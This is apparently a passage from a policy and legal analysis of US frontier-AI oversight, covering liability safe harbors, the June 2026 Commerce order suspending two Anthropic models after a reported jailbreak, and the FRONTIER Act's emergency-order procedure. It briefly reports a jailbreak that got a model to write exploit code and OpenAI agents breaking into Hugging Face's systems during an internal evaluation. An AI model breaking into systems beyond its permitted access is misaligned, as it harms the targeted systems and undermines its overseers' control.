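Now suppose the company doubts that a jury would accept the advanced program after a disaster. Once the company puts its chance of losing above 40%, the basic program becomes cheaper. At 50%, the advanced program's total expected cost rises to $62.5 million. A safe harbor for companies that buy the advanced program would remove the doubt and, in this example, halve the risk to the public.

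A safe harbor protects the public poorly if the precautions it requires are too weak. In the same example, if the legislature required only the basic program, the company would spend $10 million and no more. The expected harm to the public would be twice as high as with the advanced program, and the victims would have no claim.

Developers have other reasonable arguments for limiting their liability. Juries judge with hindsight, and after two thousand deaths almost any omitted test will look like a mistake. A company that has followed detailed federal rules may feel entitled to rely on them. But legislators and regulators know less about a new model than the company that built it, and their rules may be out of date within months. A developer that discovers a danger the rules don't mention should have to act on it, but a full safe harbor would remove much of its financial reason to do so.

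Medical devices offer a comparison. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that full approval by the Food and Drug Administration barred most state-law claims about a device's safety. Such a review took the agency about 1,200 hours on average. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had allowed suits over a device that reached the market through a quicker review, which took about 20 hours and mainly checked whether the device was similar to one already on sale. The court based both decisions on the wording of a federal statute, but the distinction is sensible, because a company has a better claim to protection when someone has examined whether its product is safe.

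Publishing a report, as SB 3444 would require, does not come close to that, and neither does an annual audit that checks whether a company followed its own plan. A favorable IVO assessment would deserve more weight, but the FRONTIER Act is right not to make it a defense, because a very useful model could pass even if it lacked a cheap safeguard.

A better safe harbor would apply only to the risk an independent body had examined, and only if the developer had disclosed everything it knew about that risk. It would end as soon as new evidence made the assessment unreliable. Even with these limits, a presumption of reasonable care would be safer than complete immunity, because victims could overcome it by proving that the developer failed to take an affordable precaution. Developers would get less certainty than they want, but they would still have a reason to fix dangers the independent body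 missed.

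## Existing and proposed federal powers to stop a model's release

Fines and lawsuits may make a developer more careful, but they do not stop it from releasing a model that officials consider dangerous. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to stop two models that Anthropic had just released, and they were offline for 18 days. Congress wrote that law for goods and technology leaving the country. Several proposals would give the government a power designed for AI models, but they differ on whether a bad test result should be enough to block a release.

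### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to two of its AI models. Anthropic risked civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied worldwide to anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire,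 Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. He didn't describe the evidence for this. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says officials had told the company only verbally about a possible jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

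According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had prompted Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a much more alarming account by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled a working cyber weapon and claimed that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

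Anthropic tested eight other models, some of them much weaker, and found that each could produce the same exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models, so outsiders could repeat the test. Lutnick's letter contained nothing they could check. If Anthropic's results are right, the order did very little to limit what attackers could do.

### Whether access to a model is an export

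Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export". Commerce normally sets license requirements through public rules, but it can also impose one on a single company immediately by sending an "is informed" letter. It has often sent these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) therefore finds nothing new in the use of such a letter, but calls the breadth of the order to Anthropic unprecedented.

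Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two provisions Lutnick relied on. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a Commerce regulation, covers items that might be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, so it is a poor basis for an order that treated a Canadian programmer in Toronto the same as a Russian intelligence officer.

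Whether someone who uses a model has received an export is a harder legal question, because the user sends a prompt and gets an answer while the weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce treated remote use of software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend those controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

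Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make access to object code an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model should make access to the model an export.

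Rozenshtein considers a different theory, which treats a model's individual answers as the controlled technology because some could contain information needed for a cyberattack. This theory is closer to the real danger, but it would justify blocking only certain answers. It would justify cutting off every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

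He called the legal framework "facially plausible" on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Mayer Brown and the Harvard Law Review wrote later, when they could examine the provisions Lutnick cited. Their analyses are more doubtful and more convincing.

### What Anthropic could have done about it

Anthropic had no right to a hearing. US Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts most export-control decisions from the federal rules on public notice, hearings and judicial review. A company therefore can't bring the usual suit challenging such a decision as arbitrary or unsupported by evidence.

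A developer can still argue that an official violated the Constitution or went beyond what the statute allows. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a federal appeals court left room for such claims under a similar exemption from judicial review in an older export law. These claims are harder to win, because an official can make a bad decision on weak evidence without exceeding their powers.

Commerce Department rules, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, let companies ask the bureau's Under Secretary to reconsider many of its actions. Even if those actions included "is informed" letters, the Under Secretary would have been reviewing an order signed by his own boss.

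Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23 and asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion, which has employees in Canada, argued among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The government withdrew the order a week later, apparently before any judge had ruled on that argument.

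Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress, including Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's co-author, also wanted an explanation. In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies.

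Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). He denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risk.

### How the order ended

On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases. He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and customers regained access to Fable the next day.

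In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. While the government was deciding whether two of Anthropic's most valuable products could return to the market, the company promised to give it more early access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. Anthropic was already working with federal testers before June, so it might have agreed to some of this anyway.

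### The voluntary system for testing models

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that made cooperation with federal testers voluntary. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets a developer give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer then choose together which partners get early access. Trump had rejected an earlier draft in May, hours before he was due to sign it. That draft allowed 90 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

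The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough for this process, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The order has no equivalent test for biology, so a model that could help someone grow a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify.

The order also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier talked about an "FDA for AI", an idea this provision rejected. The provision limits only what officials can do under that section, and they keep their powers under other laws. That is why Commerce could demand a license from Anthropic ten days later without violating the order.

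Since then the system has been less voluntary than it looks. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners because the government asked it to. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports this request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the executive order's process.

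### Approving in advance or stopping by exception

Aircraft manufacturers and drug companies need approval before they can sell a new product. The company has to show that the product is safe enough, and the product stays off the market while the regulator decides. The Food and Drug Administration usually takes about a year to review a new drug, after clinical trials that often last much longer.

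Under a power to stop by exception, a company can release its product unless an official intervenes. The official has to find the danger and justify the order. Lutnick's letter worked this way. Many regulators have both this power and the power to require approval before release. The Federal Aviation Administration approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 and grounded it in 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people.

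Advance approval is expensive because it delays safe models as well as dangerous ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model would bring $20 billion in benefits a year and a review delays it by 60 days. The delay costs about $3.3 billion. If the review lowers the probability of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by 1 in 100, it saves $10 billion on average and is worth the delay. If it lowers the probability by 1 in 10,000, it saves $100 million on average, which would justify a delay of less than two days. This example shows why it makes more sense to review only models with dangerous capabilities than to review every new model for months.

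The case for advance approval is much stronger when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. Anthropic could switch off Fable within hours, but an order to stop a model's release achieves almost nothing once people have downloaded the weights.

### How the proposals compare

In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) calls for a federal power to block dangerous models, with limits on how officials use it. OpenAI's blueprint would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, to test models before release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. The table compares these three proposals with the government's existing arrangements.

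| | Who tests | What triggers a block | Does release wait? | Internal use | Review for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 export order | Commerce Department | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | No | Foreign employees only | No hearing; few grounds for a lawsuit |
| June 2 executive order | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Nothing | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Developers can submit models still under development | No block to review |
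| Anthropic's framework | Developer and an independent evaluator | Missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | No general approval step | Developers report on it; the power to block it is unclear | Fast court review, or the agency has to sue first |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, with private assessors | Nothing | Until the test ends or a deadline passes | The required test is tied to release | No block to review |
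| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Refusing to take part or to hand over information | Until the developer complies, but not for a good result | The ban applies only to release outside the company | Ordinary court review |

*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a bill intended as a basic safety mechanism for AI agents. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy put forward an outline of a SAFE AI Act in November. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary an emergency power with its own court procedure.

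The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would bar developers from releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they joined the program, with a penalty of at least $1 million for each day of violation. The department could demand the model's code, training data and weights. But a developer that cooperated could release its model even after receiving a report that it helps people make weapons. The department would also have to propose a permanent system of federal oversight, so Congress might later add a power to block unsafe models.

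OpenAI's blueprint has a similar gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI couldn't block a release, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The blueprint relies on liability to make developers respond to bad results, and it offers no blanket safe harbor for severe harm. An unfavorable result could help victims in court, but the threat of a lawsuit is a weak substitute for stopping a release that could do more damage than the company can pay for. OpenAI would also benefit commercially, since it would keep the final decision over its own products.

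Anthropic's proposal goes further. If a developer's own risk assessment or an independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, an agency could seek a fine, block the developer's future models, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. The agency could also act if a developer skipped its evaluation or gave the evaluator too little time or access. The rules would cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if they had more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on research and development. That computing threshold is a tenth of the one in state law.

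Anthropic lists several ways to prevent abuse that legislators could choose from. One would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. Commerce then couldn't have blocked Fable on the basis of Amazon's report unless Anthropic or its evaluator had also found a significant danger. That would have prevented a hasty decision in June, but it would be a serious mistake if government testers found a real danger that a company's evaluator had missed. Anthropic would also benefit from the restriction, because it might one day be subject to an order. A better rule would let the agency use its own tests but require it to defend them before a judge.

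Even a strong power to block releases would not prevent some dangers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July did so during an internal evaluation, so there was no release to block. Anthropic proposes requiring developers to report the risks of internal use, and it sometimes uses "deployment" to include such use, but it doesn't clearly say that an agency could stop internal use.

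### Slow agencies and delayed releases

An approval system works only if the agency can test models as fast as developers produce them. Suppose five developers each release six frontier models a year, and a team of government testers needs six weeks for each model. Three teams could test 26 of the 30 models. If release had to wait for approval, the backlog would grow by four models a year. Under OpenAI's deadline, those four would be released without a completed test.

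Congress could solve this problem by funding a fourth team, which would cost very little compared with what these companies spend. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with roughly five frontier companies to cover, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. It would be better for Congress to pay for the testers than for the companies to. Anthropic's offer of staff and computing power is useful, but an agency that depends on a company's help may find it awkward to block that company's products.

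Delay also hurts security teams, who defend systems with the same model abilities that attackers use. CEPA argues that the June shutdown mainly harmed defenders. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the think tank R Street Institute, objects that all software has flaws and asks whether the government can now switch off an American model whenever someone finds one. Anthropic similarly warned that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

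This is a good argument against blocking a model over just any jailbreak, but not over a serious one. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work. Officials could use such a scale to decide when to act, but they shouldn't let the companies set the threshold, because each would have a commercial reason to set it high.

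### Political misuse

Anthropic already had reason to worry about unfair treatment. In February and March 2026, during a dispute over the use of its models in warfare and mass surveillance, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. They ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing business with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record of its reasons as "slim". The judge found the measures "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A separate case about another designation was still pending at the time.

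That history doesn't prove that the June order was retaliation. Commerce lifted it within three weeks, and the government also asked OpenAI to limit a release. But only Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties, and Hegseth publicly celebrated. Without a published standard, Anthropic could not show that the government was treating it worse than a competitor with a similar model.

Opponents of a blocking power can reasonably argue that a president who punishes a company once will do it again if Congress gives him another tool. Supporters reply that he already has one. The Institute for Law & AI argues that Congress should replace such improvised action with legislation because the company received no due process. A law that required evidence, equal treatment and a prompt hearing would make abuse harder to hide, but it would protect developers only if Congress also stopped officials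 from bypassing it. If officials could still use export-control law for the same purpose, a president who expected to lose in court could send another letter.

### Large companies and foreign rivals

Testing costs about the same whatever a developer's size. A $20 million review would cost 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 4% for one that earns $500 million. Most proposals exempt smaller developers, but a company just above the threshold would still be at a disadvantage to larger ones. A large company can also better afford a long dispute with regulators.

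Companies could also use the system against each other. Amazon's researchers wrote the report that preceded the June order. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but it also sells its own models. Nothing suggests that Amazon acted in bad faith, but Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, and a rival's report that took a leading model off the market then could be worth billions. An agency should therefore repeat any competitor's test before acting on it. In June, that might have taken only a few days.

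The objection about foreign competition depends on how far ahead the blocked model is. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls push customers toward alternatives from other countries, even inferior ones. In June, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's tests. Blocking Fable couldn't keep that capability away from anyone, and it gave customers a reason to try a Chinese model. If a model could do something dangerous that no other available model could, blocking it would allow time to fix software or prepare for an attack before competitors caught up. Regulators can't know in advance how long that would take, so a stop order should expire unless they can show that it still keeps a dangerous capability from attackers.

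## Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act and their review by courts

When the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's models in June 2026, it relied on an export law that gave the company no hearing and few grounds for a lawsuit. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would give the Commerce Secretary an emergency power designed for AI models, and it sets out what the Secretary must find to issue an order, how long the order lasts and which court can overturn it. This procedure is much fairer than the one Anthropic faced, but the government could still keep a model offline for up to 45 days before a judge could examine the evidence.

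### What the Secretary would have to find

The Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The House bill text defines this phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Read literally, a present risk meets this definition even if the harm is years away, which is broader than what most people would understand by "imminent".

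Suppose a model gives detailed help with growing a pathogen, and experts think somebody will probably misuse it within three years. The Secretary could argue that the risk is already present. The developer would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" redundant, and that Congress can't have intended an emergency power over every dangerous model. A court might well agree with the developer. Congress could settle this by specifying how soon the harm must be likely, but officials would struggle to meet a short limit because they will rarely know when an attacker plans to start.

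The Secretary wouldn't have to consider a model's benefits before issuing an emergency order, so a very useful model could pass its assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO) and still be subject to one. The power would cover every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations, including companies too small to need an IVO or an annual audit. The Secretary could act without waiting for an IVO to refer a danger.

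The finding must be in writing and give its factual basis and main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the department must also apply them in a technical assessment. This condition gives the Secretary a reason not to publish methods, because an order needs no technical assessment without them. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule her.

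The Secretary could order a restriction on a model instead of switching it off. The restriction could cover particular users, purposes or channels, or apply only while a specified safeguard is missing. In the pathogen example, an order could bar the developer from offering the model without a working biology filter but leave programmers free to use it. Section 8 allows a narrow order like this but doesn't require the Secretary to choose the narrowest one that would work.

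### The provisional order and the hearing

Every stop would begin with a provisional order, which the Secretary could issue on a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists, before making the full written finding. Normally the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard. The bill sets no length for this notice period and lets the Secretary skip it if the danger is too imminent. A Secretary who skipped it would have to explain why in writing and promptly offer the developer a chance to fix the problem afterwards. Since every order depends on an imminent risk, the Secretary would often have an argument for skipping notice.

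The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It must identify the model, describe the conduct that creates the danger and any repair that would remove it, and state the conditions for lifting the order. It must also give its preliminary basis, whereas Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic described no evidence.

The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from that request to hold it and decide. The developer is entitled to all the information the Secretary relied on. The bill makes no exception for classified material, so if an order is based on secret intelligence, the department could have to show that intelligence to a company whose staff lack security clearances.

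At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define this term, but federal contracting rules use it to mean enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not". The Secretary can choose the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order would judge its own evidence.

### How long a developer would wait for a court

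The table assumes that the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 0. It compares a developer that asks for a hearing on the last possible day with one that never asks for a hearing.

| Day | Hearing requested on day 10 | No hearing requested |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Order takes effect | Order takes effect |
| 10 | Last day to request a hearing | Last day to request a hearing |
| 11 | Department prepares or holds the hearing | Earliest possible final order, and first chance to sue over it |
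| 40 | Secretary's deadline for a decision; a final order can follow at once | No event |
| 45 | Latest possible final order; otherwise the stop ends | Latest possible final order; otherwise the stop ends |
| 55 | If the developer sued on day 45, the court must have set a schedule | Same |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it | Same |

The developer has to wait for a final order, which can take 45 days, before it can bring an ordinary legal challenge, such as a claim that the evidence was too weak or that the Secretary misread the statute. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan mentions judicial review in Washington but not this delay.

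A developer can shorten the wait by asking for a hearing early. If it applies on day 1, the Secretary must decide by day 31, and the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision. By day 38, the developer will either be free of the order or have a final order to challenge. The department can't prolong the stop by delaying the hearing, because the provisional order still lapses on day 45 and the Secretary can't issue a final order until the hearing decision is made.

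A developer that skips the hearing takes a risk. The Secretary might issue a final order on day 11, which would let the developer go to court about a month sooner than it could after a slow hearing. But the Secretary could wait until day 45, and by then the developer would have given up its right to see the evidence at a hearing where the Secretary carries the burden of proof. The bill also leaves open whether the developer could later raise objections in court that it hadn't raised with the department.

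The biggest gap in court review arises when no final order follows a provisional one. The Secretary could stop a model for 45 days and let the order lapse without ever having to defend the evidence before a judge. The June restrictions on Anthropic ended after 18 days. If Commerce had imposed them through a provisional order under section 8 and withdrawn it after 18 days, Anthropic would have had no ordinary claim against the order.

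Under the bill, a further provisional order against substantially the same activity must rest on materially different facts, but even one order can be expensive. A model that brings in $10 billion a year would earn about $1.2 billion in 45 days, and section 8 provides no compensation for a mistaken stop.

The bill lets developers immediately bring claims that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. This wording doesn't clearly cover a claim that section 8 is valid but the Secretary used it to punish a political opponent. A judge might hear that claim anyway, because the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be explicit if it wants to keep constitutional claims out of court. Given the Trump administration's earlier measures against Anthropic, Congress should explicitly allow such claims.

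### Final orders, renewals and rescission

A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. With three full renewals, a stop could last 405 days.

The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets the conditions stated in it or the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer can apply for this at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. After a refusal, the Secretary can reject a second application without much consideration unless it rests on new facts. The bill expressly lets courts review renewals but has no matching provision for refusals to lift an order.

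The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions where necessary. Provisional orders would go only to congressional committees, within three days. Section 8 would not stop a developer from announcing that it had received a provisional order, but the Secretary could keep a model offline for six weeks without telling its users why.

### Modified models and penalties

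Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers versions of the model that someone has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. This prevents a developer from making a trivial change and releasing the same model under a new name. But if the developer in the pathogen example fixed its model by retraining it to refuse dangerous questions, the order would still apply to the retrained model until the Secretary lifted it. An order suspending all development could forbid the retraining itself, so the Secretary would need to make an exception for it.

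An order also covers later models whose training relies substantially on the stopped model's outputs, weights or internal representations. Developers often use one model to produce training data for the next, so an order against one model could delay its successor.

An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts with them in the forbidden activity. A cloud company that hosts the model for the developer would probably have to obey, but someone who downloaded published weights before the order and runs them independently would not.

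Breaking an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million per violation for each day it continued. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it might find one fine affordable. The criminal penalties are more likely to deter it. Anyone who willfully breaks an order, or directs somebody else to break it, could face up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The US Attorney General could also get an injunction without showing the irreparable harm that courts normally require.

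A developer could challenge the validity of a final order only in a separate lawsuit, not in a penalty case. The Supreme Court accepted a similar restriction for wartime price controls in *Yakus v. United States* (1944) because the law gave sellers another way to challenge them. A developer would have no comparable way to challenge a provisional order that never becomes final. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the court held that prosecutors can't treat an administrative order as conclusive proof of part of a crime if the defendant had no meaningful chance of judicial review. An executive charged with defying a provisional order could rely on that ruling.

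### What the judge would decide

The federal district court in Washington, D.C. would hear all ordinary challenges to emergency orders, and would have to set a schedule within 10 days of the developer's lawsuit. The losing side could appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 30 days of the final judgment. Both courts would have to handle the case as quickly as possible, but neither would have a deadline for ruling.

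The judge could overturn a final order if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law", the usual standard for reviewing federal agency decisions. The judge asks whether the Secretary considered the relevant evidence and gave a rational explanation, and doesn't decide independently whether the model is dangerous. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned an agency's decision to drop a car safety rule, partly because the agency hadn't considered an obvious alternative. A developer could cite that case against a Secretary who shut down a whole model without considering whether a biology filter would be enough.

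In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court wrote that a reviewing court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes scientific predictions. The Secretary could ask for the same deference when predicting what a model might enable an attacker to do. That request would be less convincing if the department had no published methods and no technical assessment, because the court would have little expert work to defer to.

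Judges don't owe the same deference to the Secretary's reading of the statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the courts' practice of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The judge would therefore decide independently what "imminent" means, and might then defer to the Secretary on whether the facts fit that meaning. A developer with a weak technical case could still win if the judge defined "imminent" narrowly.

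The parties would also dispute whether competitors' models already offer the same help. The weapons part of the definition covers only assistance that is "not publicly available", so a developer could argue that its model falls outside that part if anyone can get the same help from a rival's public model. The government would point out that the bill's exclusion for public information requires a source "other than a foundation model". Congress may have wanted to stop developers from using one another's dangerous releases as an excuse, but the two provisions are not clearly consistent. Anthropic's June tests, in which weaker models produced the same exploit code, would have raised this question.

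Filing a lawsuit doesn't pause the order. Courts can normally pause an agency's decision while they consider a case if the challenger is likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. Under Section 8, however, the court can pause a final order "only if the court determines" that the order is unlawful. Read literally, this means the judge would have to decide the case before pausing the order. If that took two months, the developer would have been offline for more than 100 days, even if it won.

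This restriction is hard to justify. The Secretary may have good reasons for acting before the evidence is complete, but by day 45 the department has had time to collect evidence and hold a hearing. A judge who thinks the order is probably unlawful should be able to pause it, or at least narrow it, after weighing the danger to the public.

### The only route, even for the President

Section 8 would be the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that received any other kind of order on that ground could go to the Washington court immediately, without waiting 45 days, and the order would be unenforceable.

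This clause is meant to stop officials from falling back on their older powers, but it applies only to action they take "in whole or in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick based the June order on possible diversion to foreign military intelligence, so in a similar case the government could argue that section 8 didn't apply. The developer would have to persuade a judge that the stated reason wasn't the whole reason. A broad reading of "imminent" would help the developer, because more federal restrictions would then have to go through section 8.

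A President might also claim constitutional authority that Congress can't limit. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court rejected President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in an influential concurrence that presidential power is weakest when the President acts against the will of Congress. A President who bypassed section 8 would be in that position because of the exclusivity clause.

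Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act could conflict with other bills. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes H.R. 9917, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Under section 8, no other law may be read as authorizing such an order unless it expressly refers to that section. If Congress passed both bills, it would need to add that reference to H.R. 9917 or decide which department was in charge.

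The two powers also cover different situations. Representative Ted Lieu's bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems that companies offer to others. It wouldn't cover the July attack on Hugging Face, which began during an internal test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released. Section 8 covers development and internal use, so it would let the Secretary act in such a case if the danger were large enough.

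### Due process

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of liberty or property without due process of law. Due process often requires a hearing beforehand, but courts make exceptions for emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let city officials seize poultry they believed was rotten and give the owner a hearing in court later. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that allowed federal inspectors to stop work at a mine immediately if they found an imminent danger. A provisional order without notice would therefore probably be constitutional if the danger were real.

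The delay after an emergency order is easier to challenge. The mining law in *Hodel* let operators ask for temporary relief, gave officials five days to respond, and allowed operators to challenge the decision in court. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled for a suspended racehorse trainer because New York's rules didn't guarantee him a prompt hearing after the suspension began. Section 8 guarantees a hearing, but a developer might wait up to 40 days for the result.

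The government would cite *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), in which the Supreme Court accepted a procedure for suspended bank officials that allowed 30 days to hold a hearing and another 60 to decide. Section 8 is faster. But in *Mallen* a grand jury, which is independent of the agency, had already found reason to indict the official. Under section 8, a provisional order can take effect without anyone outside the agency reviewing the evidence.

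A developer would therefore probably lose a constitutional challenge to the whole timetable. It would have a stronger case against a particular order if the Secretary had skipped notice without good reason and relied on a claim that a few days of testing could have disproved. But the bill's exception for constitutional claims may not allow the developer to bring that case early enough for a ruling to help.

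### Free speech

Developers could argue that a stop order is a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it occurs. They could build on *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute about export controls on encryption, in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Courts almost never allow prior restraints. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

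If courts applied *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) to stop orders, section 8 would be at serious risk of being struck down. The case concerned a state board that licensed films. The Supreme Court required the censor to approve a film or go to court within a short time, and to carry the burden of proof there. Under section 8, the Commerce Secretary wouldn't have to go to court, and the developer might have to wait 45 days before it could.

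Courts would probably distinguish between what code expresses and what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an injunction against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the injunction targeted the program's function. An order against a model that can break into computer networks would also target function. Model weights are also harder to describe as speech than source code is, because people can't read them to learn an idea.

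The government's argument is weaker when a model answers questions in words, since an explanation of a dangerous process looks much like a page from a textbook. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, discussed earlier, the judge wasn't prepared at an early stage of the case to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but other courts don't have to follow her. An order that only stopped a model from helping with weapons would be easier to defend than one that also stopped people from using it to write essays or discuss politics. The Secretary therefore has a legal reason to keep orders narrow, even though section 8 doesn't require it.

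### How aviation and consumer-product regulators do it

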